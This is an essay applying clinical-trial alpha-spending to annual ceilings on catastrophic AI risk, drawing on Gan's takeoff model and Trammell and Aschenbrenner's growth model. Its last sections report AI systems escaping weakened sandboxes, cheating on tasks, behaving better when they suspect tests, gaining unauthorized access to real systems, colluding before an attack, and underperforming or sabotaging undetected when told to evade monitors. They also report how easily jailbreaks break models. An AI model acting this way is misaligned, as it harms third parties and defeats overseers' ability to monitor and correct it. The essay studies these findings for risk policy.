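Medical statisticians have divided a finite allowance of risk over time since the 1980s. A trial of a useless drug has some chance of making the drug look effective, and researchers usually cap that chance at a fixed level such as 5 percent. They also want to check the results during the trial so they can stop early if the drug clearly works or does harm, but every check gives a useless drug another chance to look effective. *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) points out that if researchers monitor the data continuously from the very start and never change the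 standard of evidence, a useless drug is certain to meet that standard eventually, however strict it is. A constant annual ceiling on catastrophic AI risk fails for a similar reason.

Their solution, now called alpha-spending, treats the 5 percent as a sum to spend. Before the data come in, the researchers choose a function that starts at zero and rises to 5 percent by the planned end of the trial. At each look, they may spend the amount by which the function has risen since the previous look. The function and the dates of the looks so far determine the standard of evidence for each look, so the researchers do not need to know how many more looks there will be.

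Spending functions came out of a practical problem, which DeMets and Lan (1994) describe in *Interim analysis*. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. Its safety board planned seven reviews on calendar dates, but the statistical rule assumed that the same number of deaths would occur between reviews. The board stopped the trial after the sixth review, almost a year early, because patients on the drug were surviving better. Critics later asked how the rule would have worked if the board had met at other times. A spending function lets a board hold unscheduled reviews. In a later trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats, the board used this flexibility and ended the trial after less than 10 percent of the expected events, because the drugs were causing harm.

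An AI regulator could do the same. If the schedule fixes how much hazard is permitted up to each date, an extra inspection does not change the total. But the choice of inspection dates can be abused. DeMets and Lan cite an analysis showing that researchers who exploit it as fully as possible can double the error rate, though the increase is much smaller with the most common spending functions. For AI, this is a reason to let the inspectors choose the dates.

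Spending functions also show that an allowance need not be largest at the start. Of the three that Lan and DeMets discuss, one spends 62 percent of the total by the time half the data are in, and another spends evenly. The third spends less than 12 percent of a total of 0.05 by the halfway point and saves nearly all of the rest for the end. They recommend it when the long-term effect of a treatment matters most.

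A ceiling that falls from the first day allows much of its total risk early, which may be a poor match for AI. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the total hazard at full speed comes in the last 3 of the 18 months. A ceiling could instead start low, rise for the dangerous period and then fall. For example, 0.2 percent a year for five years and 1 percent a year for the next five would add up to 0.06. The ceiling would then have to fall by 20 percent a year to stay within the remaining 0.04. But the limit would be loosest when AI was most dangerous. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in the transition, because the risk of going too fast is greatest then and because smarter AI systems can do more useful safety research with the extra time.

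### From one trial to an endless sequence of tests

Unlike a clinical trial, the future of AI may have no end, so a closer precedent is the extension of alpha-spending to an unlimited number of tests. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, give the example of an international project to study the effects of disabling individual genes in mice, with 20,000 strains planned over about ten years. Researchers kept testing new hypotheses as the data arrived, and they wanted to limit the chance of even one false discovery across all the tests without knowing how many there would be.

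The method gives each test a share of the total error allowance, and the shares add up to one. The share for test number i is commonly proportional to 1/i². If the total is 5 percent, the first test gets 3 percent, the tenth 0.03 percent and the hundredth 0.0003 percent. These are power-law schedules with test numbers in place of years, and the exponent has the same effect. After 100 tests, an exponent of 2 leaves 0.6 percent of the allowance unused, an exponent of 1.6 leaves 4.6 percent, and an exponent of 1.1, which Tian and Ramdas used for the mouse data, leaves 60 percent. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) includes a sequence that falls even more slowly, in which 1/i is divided by a power of the logarithm of i. If that power is 2, the number of tests must be roughly squared to halve the unused share.

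Tian and Ramdas also compared exponents by the expected number of real effects found, using a simple model where every test has the same chance of involving a real effect. If the tests continue forever, the best exponent is as close to 1 as possible, because a slow decline leaves some ability to detect effects in much later tests. If the tests stop after a known number, the best exponent is higher, because a slow decline leaves unused the part of the allowance saved for tests that never happen. This best exponent falls as the number of tests grows. The same reasoning applies to an annual ceiling if the danger from AI might end, but the best exponent may not be the same, because a regulator would be trying to make the limits feasible.

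If researchers know the number of tests, they can divide the allowance equally. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) covers trials that new treatments can join at any time, so nobody knows the final number. An equal split then needs a maximum number of treatments, and any treatment beyond it gets an allowance of zero, just as an annual ceiling of 1 percent for ten years would be followed by zero. Falling shares avoid the cut-off but give later treatments a much smaller chance of passing.

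### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The statisticians' mathematics applies almost unchanged to extinction risk. They limit the chance of one or more false discoveries, and a limit on extinction risk also counts only whether the event ever happens. Both rely on the fact that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that for plain alpha-spending this holds however the tests depend on one another. This matters for AI because the same companies, methods and hidden flaws persist from year to year. More efficient versions do not count tests with clearly strong or clearly weak results against the allowance, but Tian and Ramdas's proofs for these versions cover only tests that are independent or depend only on recent ones.

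A regulator could change the shape of the schedule later, and the bound would still hold as long as the new ceilings added up to no more than what remained of the total, because each annual ceiling limits the new year's risk given everything that has happened so far. Lan and DeMets, by contrast, require researchers to choose the spending function before they see any data. If the researchers changed it after noticing a trend, the error rate could rise, because the same data count again at every later look.

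The largest difference is that a statistician's error allowance directly limits a test's error rate, while a regulator's ceiling only states a requirement. A test with an allowance of 0.001 percent has an error rate of at most 0.001 percent, because the allowance determines how strong the evidence must be. Under a ceiling of 0.001 percent, the actual hazard still depends on the AI systems in the world, including those already released, and there may be no known way to bring it down that far. The statistician can also calculate the error rate from the known behaviour of random data, whereas a regulator would have to rely on expert estimates of the probability of an event that has never happened.

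The two also differ in what happens when the allowance runs low. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes "alpha-death", in which the allowance for each new test becomes so small that researchers can hardly confirm any discoveries, though they stay within the limit. If an annual ceiling falls below the lowest hazard developers can achieve, they have to stop operating the dangerous systems or exceed the limit, and stopping may not be enough if other people already have copies.

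Statisticians have ways to avoid alpha-death, but these would be unsafe for AI. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) describes one of them, alpha-investing, in which each discovery restores some of the allowance. This suits research in which a few false discoveries among many real ones do little harm. Earlier successes cannot offset a catastrophe that ends human control, so a medical breakthrough achieved with AI should not entitle developers to a higher ceiling the following year.

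## How fast must safety improve if the danger grows with AI capability?

Developers under a falling ceiling have to reduce a danger that grows as their systems become more capable. Unprotected hazard is the hazard that AI of a given capability would pose without safety work, and protection is the factor by which safety work divides it. If the world's AI systems have an unprotected hazard of 20 percent a year and protection is 20, the actual hazard is 1 percent a year.

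To keep the actual hazard under the ceiling, protection must be at least the unprotected hazard divided by the ceiling. For developers who start at the ceiling, protection must grow at the growth rate of unprotected hazard plus the rate at which the ceiling falls. Over a year, protection must multiply by the growth factor of unprotected hazard divided by the share of the ceiling that remains at year's end.

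Suppose the ceiling falls by 10 percent a year. If unprotected hazard doubles every year, protection must multiply by 2/0.9, or about 2.2, each year. If unprotected hazard doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, and protection must multiply by 8/0.9, or about 8.9. Even a constant ceiling would require factors of 2 and 8, so the growing danger accounts for nearly all of the required improvement.

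The same calculation gives the factor by which protection must grow in the first year under each of the running example's three schedules. The smooth geometric schedule falls by 9.5 percent a year, so its factors are slightly lower than those above.

| Growth of unprotected hazard | Constant ceiling | Geometric | Power-law | Stepwise (yearly average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
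| Doubles every year | 2.00 | 2.21 | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Doubles every four months | 8.00 | 8.84 | 9.68 | 9.19 |

By year 10, the power-law and stepwise schedules require about 1.5 times as much protection as the geometric one. If unprotected hazard doubles every four months, a little over two months of further capability growth raises the required protection by the same factor. While AI is advancing that fast, regulators would gain more by slowing it slightly than by choosing a better schedule. The choice of schedule matters more once capability growth slows, because developers then mainly have to keep up with the falling ceiling.

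Developers whose combined hazard starts above the ceiling also need a one-off increase in protection. If that hazard is ten times the ceiling, they must multiply protection by ten before the yearly factors apply.

The relation also limits how fast unprotected hazard can grow. If developers can at most double protection each year while the ceiling falls by 10 percent a year, the limit is 80 percent a year. If hazard would otherwise grow faster, they have to slow the growth of capability or withdraw systems.

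Nobody knows how fast unprotected hazard is growing. The trends researchers can measure are in the inputs to AI development. For example, Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or quadrupled each year. If hazard rose in proportion to training compute and the risk ceiling fell 10 percent a year, protection would have to multiply by 4.4 each year. The factor would be 2.2 if hazard rose with the square root of compute, and 17.8 if it rose with the square. No one has measured which of these is closest, so a regulator cannot work out from the compute trend alone how fast safety must improve.

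### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a frontier developer that has to build up protection while it develops stronger systems. In the main scenario, the transition from automated coding to AI that outperforms experts, which Gan calls the takeoff period, takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project.

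At full speed, the developer gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors.

Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. When it gets its usual 5 percent of compute, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all compute into safety gives the research 20 times as much compute but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. This is because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since developers also learn by studying the models they have deployed, and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

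The actual hazard is the sum of state hazard and step hazard, divided by the protection that safety knowledge provides. The two kinds of hazard are equally large at full speed. Without any safety knowledge, their sum would rise from about 0.005 a month at the start of the takeoff period to 5.6 a month at the end. At the final rate, the average wait for a catastrophe would be five or six days. Unprotected hazard would grow roughly 1,200-fold while compute grows eightfold, so it would double about every 1.8 months, more than twice as fast as in the faster case above.

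The regulator must make two promises before it knows how productive safety research is. The first is to cap the hazard for the whole industry at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month per company if there are three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the roughly one year that a rival country would need to catch up.

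At the end of the takeoff period, the final model's unprotected state hazard is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months of learning. It has 30 months, 18 of full-speed development and 12 of permitted delay.

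This leaves some room for safety research to be less productive than the scenario assumes. But if it is less than 57 percent as productive (17.2 divided by 30), developers cannot produce the required knowledge in time, so no rule can keep both promises. Even 57 percent may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the final model.

Gan finds a sufficient level of productivity by constructing a policy called learn-then-replay. The developer puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have taken 50 percent of the total takes only 12.5 percent, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Gan's analysis leaves open whether any policy would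 work between 57 and 69 percent.

At 69 percent productivity, learn-then-replay reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the assumed productivity, the chance falls to 2 percent. Customers receive no service until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent and leave an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

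### The ceiling alone permits a 77 percent chance

These probabilities are low because the policy keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the 30 months. If the hazard were at the ceiling throughout, the cumulative hazard would be 0.0492 × 30, or 1.48, and the chance of catastrophe would be 77.2 percent, slightly higher than at full speed without regulation. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly but would have the same deadline problem.

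A flat ceiling can increase the danger when safety research is weak. In the scenario, a developer meets the ceiling by slowing down as much as necessary and moving the freed compute into safety. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, this takes 25 months of delay, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. The 52-month delay raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 95 percent, because the monthly hazard is lower but accumulates over many more months. This assumes that the chance at full speed stays at 75 percent when safety research is weaker. If weaker research instead raises the full-speed chance, the ceiling lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points at half productivity and raises it by less than 1 point at a quarter.

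In theory, a finite total would rule out this outcome, because developing more slowly would not increase the developer's allowance. If safety research were too weak to reduce the hazard, the developer would use up the total and have to stop.

### The inputs are judgments

Every important number in the scenario depends on someone's judgment. Gan writes that the inputs are not estimates and that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. The assumed productivity of that research comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a regime of risk assessments would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats the regime as a one-year pause at the start, during which compute stands still and safety research continues at its usual share, and calculates how productive the research must be for the pause to cut the risk that much.

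The assumed level of risk and the length of the takeoff have little effect on the two productivity thresholds. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. When Gan reruns the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent, the thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69, partly because Gan lowers the ceiling in line with the risk. With a takeoff period of 36 months, the thresholds fall only slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59.

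The assumption that safety knowledge stays useful matters much more. If half of that knowledge stops working by the time developers reach the final model, learn-then-replay requires safety research to be 7 percent more productive than assumed. This is a serious possibility because a method for detecting deception in a weak model could fail on a stronger one that understands the method.

Such losses also affect when a developer should pause. Under the scenario's assumptions, a 12-month pause devoted to safety works best at the start, cutting the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If half the knowledge fades and research becomes three times as productive on stronger models, the best time to start is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk. But neither pause keeps the hazard below the scenario's ceiling once development resumes, because the developer goes back to devoting its usual 5 percent share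 to safety.

### What a falling ceiling adds to this calculation

Gan's ceiling is constant, but the same arithmetic works for a falling one. If the ceiling fell by 10 percent a year, it would be 23 percent lower after 30 months. Developers would need 18.3 months of learning instead of 17.2, and the lowest workable productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.61. In this model, each year of decline requires about two more weeks of research at full effort.

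The ceiling's starting level matters far more than its decline. The running example's ceiling starts at 1 percent a year for all developers together, or about 0.083 percent a month, which is 59 times stricter than Gan's ceiling. In the scenario, the first model of the takeoff period already has a state hazard of 0.235 percent a month, or 2.8 percent a year, so developers would break the ceiling on the first day even if they stopped all further development.

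The running example is more realistic if the danger is smaller. The table applies Gan's method to the example at each of the full-speed risks above. The last column shows the shortest possible learning period if all compute goes to safety research. That period has to fit within 30 months.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | State hazard of the first model, per year | Minimum learning time for the final model |
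|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 36 months |
| 25% | 0.59% | 29 months |
| 10% | 0.21% | 24 months |
| 5% | 0.10% | 21 months |

Even at 25 percent, the developer would have almost no compute to spare for building the final model. At 5 or 10 percent it would have some, but these are minimum times because they leave out step hazard. A ceiling of 1 percent a year is therefore probably not achievable under the AI Futures Project's view of the danger, at least with only a year's delay, but it may be achievable under the typical AI researcher's view.

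### Danger that continues after the takeoff period

Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, for example because AI that beats top experts and is still under control can help align its successors. The total hazard is then finite regardless of the ceiling after that period. An appendix considers two versions in which state hazard continues after the last milestone.

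In both versions, capability stops growing while safety research continues at its usual pace, so the hazard keeps falling by 8.3 percent a month. In one, a quarter of the total hazard at full speed comes after the takeoff period. In the other, the hazard continues from the full level of the final model's state hazard, which puts about 83 percent of the total after the takeoff period. Gan keeps the overall chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75 percent in both, so adding hazard after the takeoff period reduces the hazard during it.

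Rules that delay the end of the takeoff period become more valuable when hazard continues after the final milestone, because safety knowledge gained just before the milestone also reduces the later hazard. The flat ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points in the main scenario, by 19.8 points when a quarter of the hazard comes later, and by 52.3 points when state hazard continues at its full level. A 12-month pause devoted to safety research lowers the chance by 54 to 56 points in all three cases.

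The later danger has a finite total because the appendix assumes that capability stays constant and that each month of safety research removes the same percentage of the remaining hazard forever. The hazard then falls by 64 percent a year, compared with 10 percent in the running example.

If capability keeps growing, the result depends on the relation at the start of this section. Protection multiplies by about 2.8 a year at the usual research share. If unprotected hazard doubled every year, the actual hazard would still fall by 29 percent a year. If unprotected hazard doubled every four months, the actual hazard would nearly triple each year, and its total would be infinite. In that case, developers would have to raise safety research from 5 percent of compute to about 52 percent to make the actual hazard fall as fast as the running example's geometric ceiling. A flat ceiling would require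 about 46 percent.

The total could also be infinite if new ideas for safety research gradually ran out. Suppose capability stays constant but protection grows only in proportion to elapsed time. The hazard then follows the plain hyperbolic schedule, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before, and catastrophe is certain. For the total to be finite, protection has to grow faster, for example with the square of elapsed time.

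### A society that buys its safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect protection to keep growing over the long run. In their model, society spends part of its income on safety each year. As technology advances, people become richer and more willing to give up consumption to protect what they have. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economic hypothesis that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

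Technology at level A allows society to consume up to A. Society consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest, either by spending on safety or by banning dangerous but profitable activities. The hazard is proportional to A^α·x^β. In this section's terms, the unprotected hazard is proportional to A^α and protection is 1/x^β. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the unprotected hazard, and halving consumption at a given level of technology divides the hazard by four.

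A planner chooses x each year to best balance consumption and survival, giving less weight to benefits further in the future. While society is poor, extra consumption is worth so much that the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard grows with technology. Once society is rich enough, the planner starts to cut x.

Whether the total hazard is finite depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and the total benefit of consumption has an upper limit.

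- If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a constant percentage each year. Its total is finite, and the long-run survival probability is above zero.
- If γ equals 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, as in the plain hyperbolic schedule, and catastrophe is certain.
- If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero, and catastrophe is also certain.

The planner weighs the benefit of a little more consumption against the risk of losing everything. When γ is above 1, the value of civilisation stops growing while extra consumption matters less and less, so the planner accepts an ever smaller risk. When γ is below 1, extra consumption stays valuable enough that the planner keeps accepting the same level of risk.

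Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ = 1.5 and technology that grows by 2 percent a year. Of that 2 percent, about 0.8 points eventually go to higher consumption and 1.2 points to greater sacrifices for safety. Protection then grows by 2.4 percent a year while the unprotected hazard grows by 2 percent, so the actual hazard falls by only 0.4 percent a year. With these parameters, today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year, and it peaks at a little under 0.2 percent about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today on is about 65 percent, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 0.43, more than four times the running example's total.

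A planner who acts optimally by the usual economic standards would therefore accept much more risk than the running example allows. At the same parameter values, technology would have to grow by about 65 percent a year for the hazard to fall as fast as the running example's geometric ceiling. A falling ceiling would have to require more safety than a society would choose just because it was getting richer.

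### What breaks the result

Safety spending must be effective enough that β exceeds α. Otherwise, society cannot reduce the hazard even by putting all of its extra income into safety, and catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. If advancing technology itself creates part of the hazard, β must also outweigh the effect of faster progress. For AI, the question is whether safety spending reduces risk by more than the next improvement in capability adds, and nobody has measured that either.

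Technology also has to keep advancing fast enough. If it stops, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain, and very slow growth has the same result. With the illustration's values, if technology grows in proportion to the fourth power of elapsed time, the hazard falls too slowly for its total to be finite. The exponent would have to be above 5.

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that policy is optimal. The planner considers the value of the whole future, discounted at 2 percent a year, whereas a competing AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite an argument by Shulman and Thornley that governments spend far less on preventing catastrophe than even conventional cost-benefit analysis would justify. A binding ceiling could partly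 replace the planner if governments set and enforced it.

An earlier version of the model, in Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, was less optimistic. In that version, society also chooses the direction of its research, and risk rises and falls in the same way for moderate parameter values. But in the draft's abstract, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly. Aschenbrenner also wrote there that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

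According to *Summary*, a forum post about the philosopher David Thorstad's work, he considers that earlier version the best argument that today's risk is temporary, but objects that it ties risk to consumption when the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. If so, a society would not become much safer by consuming a smaller share of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model answers this criticism, and it partly does, because the hazard now rises with technology regardless of how much people consume. But the model still assumes that giving up enough consumption can offset the danger from any technology, which is roughly what Thorstad doubts.

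One participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises another objection, doubting that hurrying through the dangerous period would help if the peak in risk were high enough, as it might be with advanced AI. The objection holds if protection takes time to build. In Gan's scenario, for example, a year's pause for safety research at the start prevents most of the danger. The objection fails in a model where the hazard depends only on the level of technology, because passing through a dangerous level faster always means less exposure to it.

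In the newer, December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, quotes a passage in which faster growth can add risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Even then, some growth is safer than none as long as existing technology poses any risk.

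The two models have different implications for speed because they assume different sources of protection. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, protection comes from wealth, so faster growth brings it sooner, whereas in Gan's it comes from months of research, so faster development leaves less time to build it. Willingness to pay may matter most over centuries. But during a takeoff of two or three years, AI companies could already afford to move much more of their compute into safety, and would be limited mainly by how quickly that research produced protection.

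## Is there evidence that AI risk can fall that fast?

Researchers have not measured protection directly, but they have measured how long experts need to break a model's safeguards, how often models misbehave in tests, and how much automated research improves scores on safety benchmarks. To stay under a ceiling that falls by 10 percent a year, protection has to grow 1.5-fold every six months if unprotected hazard doubles annually, and 3.0-fold if it doubles every four months. Several of the measures have improved by much more than that, but each is a proxy for the hazard, and the incidents of 2026 show how much such proxies can miss.

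### Safeguards against misuse

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test frontier models by looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer many kinds of harmful request despite its training and filters. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Jailbreaking the later one required a new method and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

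But two systems are not enough to establish a rate, and the comparison covers only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a jailbreak time of five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

The time an expert needs also doesn't measure the probability of catastrophe. Seven hours of work would deter someone acting on impulse but would hardly slow a group that has spent months preparing an attack, so the hazard from such a group might not fall at all. AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

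Repeated attempts weaken other measures too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports the chance that a single attempt to extract help with chemical weapons succeeds. Among models measured in November 2026, the chance was 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, fifty of them would give an attacker a 95 percent chance of at least one success against the Google model and a 51 percent chance against the OpenAI one. The fourfold difference per attempt would shrink to less than twofold over fifty attempts.

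AISI found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation, and developers' effort on defences seemed to matter most. Safeguards will therefore not improve just because models do, but a ceiling could help by giving every developer a reason to put more effort into them.

A limit on all developers together depends heavily on those who spend least on protection. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four frontier models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. If four developers start with equal hazards and two of them improve their protection 40-fold while the others do nothing, the combined hazard falls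 by only 49 percent.

The wider market looks worse. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes how Tech against Terrorism, a London group, tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist would need answered. All but two gave useful help. A user who claimed to be a safety researcher got a usable answer in 16.9 percent of cases, about nine times as often as a user who claimed to be a terrorist. Many safeguards evidently respond to the user's stated purpose, which an attacker can invent.

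### Misbehaviour in tests

For a catastrophe that an AI system itself causes, the closest available measure is how often models break rules during tests. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model, that it had deliberately weakened. In most scenarios, the model could complete the task only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The rate fell 13-fold in about five months, while even the faster growth of hazard would require only a 2.5-fold improvement over that time.

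OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a smaller improvement. In simulations of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside tests suggest that the leading developers' gains are not just a product of their own testing methods. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

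The rate of misbehaviour per task is a weak guide to the hazard per year. If misbehaviour per task halves while the number of tasks doubles, the total stays the same. Each case can also do more damage as models become more capable. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI places at its Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

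Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often voiced a suspicion that a task was a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In an extreme case, a model might escape in 39 percent of the scenarios it takes to be real and never in those it suspects are tests. If it suspected 92 percent of them, its measured escape rate would be 3.1 percent, the same as Mythos 5.2's, even if its behaviour outside tests had not changed. There is no evidence that test recognition explains the whole fall, but it could explain part of it, and the published rates are not enough to rule that out.

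Anthropic also tried to slow the growth of unprotected hazard. During training, it limited gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures. It says performance on those skills is roughly level with Opus 5.5.

### Safety research done by AI

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude worked as an automated safety researcher. For each of ten failures, including deception and excessive flattery, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a smaller model and tested the result, over many rounds. Depending on the failure, the methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score.

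Closing 26 percent of the gap cuts the measured failure by a factor of 1.35, closing 85 percent (the average for deception) cuts it by a factor of 6.7, and closing 96 percent cuts it by a factor of 25. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These are large gains for a few weeks of computing, but a falling ceiling requires a similar gain every year. A model that has closed most of the gap on a benchmark has little room left to improve on it.

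The comparison with people overstates Claude's advantage. Six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20 percent of the gap on deception, but they had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while Claude submitted more than 150 attempts. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

A second experiment came closer to real conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to make an early version of Opus 4.8 safer. Opus 4.8 is the stronger model, and this version had not yet gone through most of its safety training. Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent after Anthropic's full process. The automated method needed about 15,000 times less training data. Getting nearly the same protection this way could free researchers for other work, but it did not produce a safer model than Anthropic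 already had.

Anthropic cautions that some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark to capture, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. It also notes that a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts, including some that took the test answers from a remote server.

Automated research will speed up AI development as well as safety work. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 to warn that using AI to develop its successors could greatly accelerate progress in 2027. They had no reliable evidence that existing safety mechanisms would keep more powerful systems under control. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems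 miss could pass into later models. AISI's leaders acknowledge that these are conjectures and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

### What the tests missed in 2026

The AI safety newsletter *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before their July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

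Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed the earliest, from January. That case was discovered in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

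Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Most of those transcripts gave a model no opportunity to attack anyone. Only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, so the rate among relevant transcripts was at least 50 times higher than four in 481 million.

Biased reasoning, which Anthropic examined in the incidents, has become less common across its released models, and the company thinks updated training environments are the likely cause. But Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning that misalignment this severe was present. It therefore misjudged the level of misalignment even while the trend was improving, and a ceiling on annual risk limits the level rather than the trend.

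OpenAI's models have become harder to monitor. Developers often look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage without monitors catching it. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests with instructions to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often overall.

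The problem extends beyond one model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let AISI catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. This could distort the measures above, because misbehaviour that leaves fewer traces is flagged less often. It is also an example of safety knowledge losing value as AI models improve, which was the most important assumption in Gan's model.

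Anthropic's overall assessment became more pessimistic as these incidents emerged. The company judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document released with the model, still described the alignment risk of Fable 5, the company's strongest widely available model, as very low. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low". The rating stayed at low for the November models.

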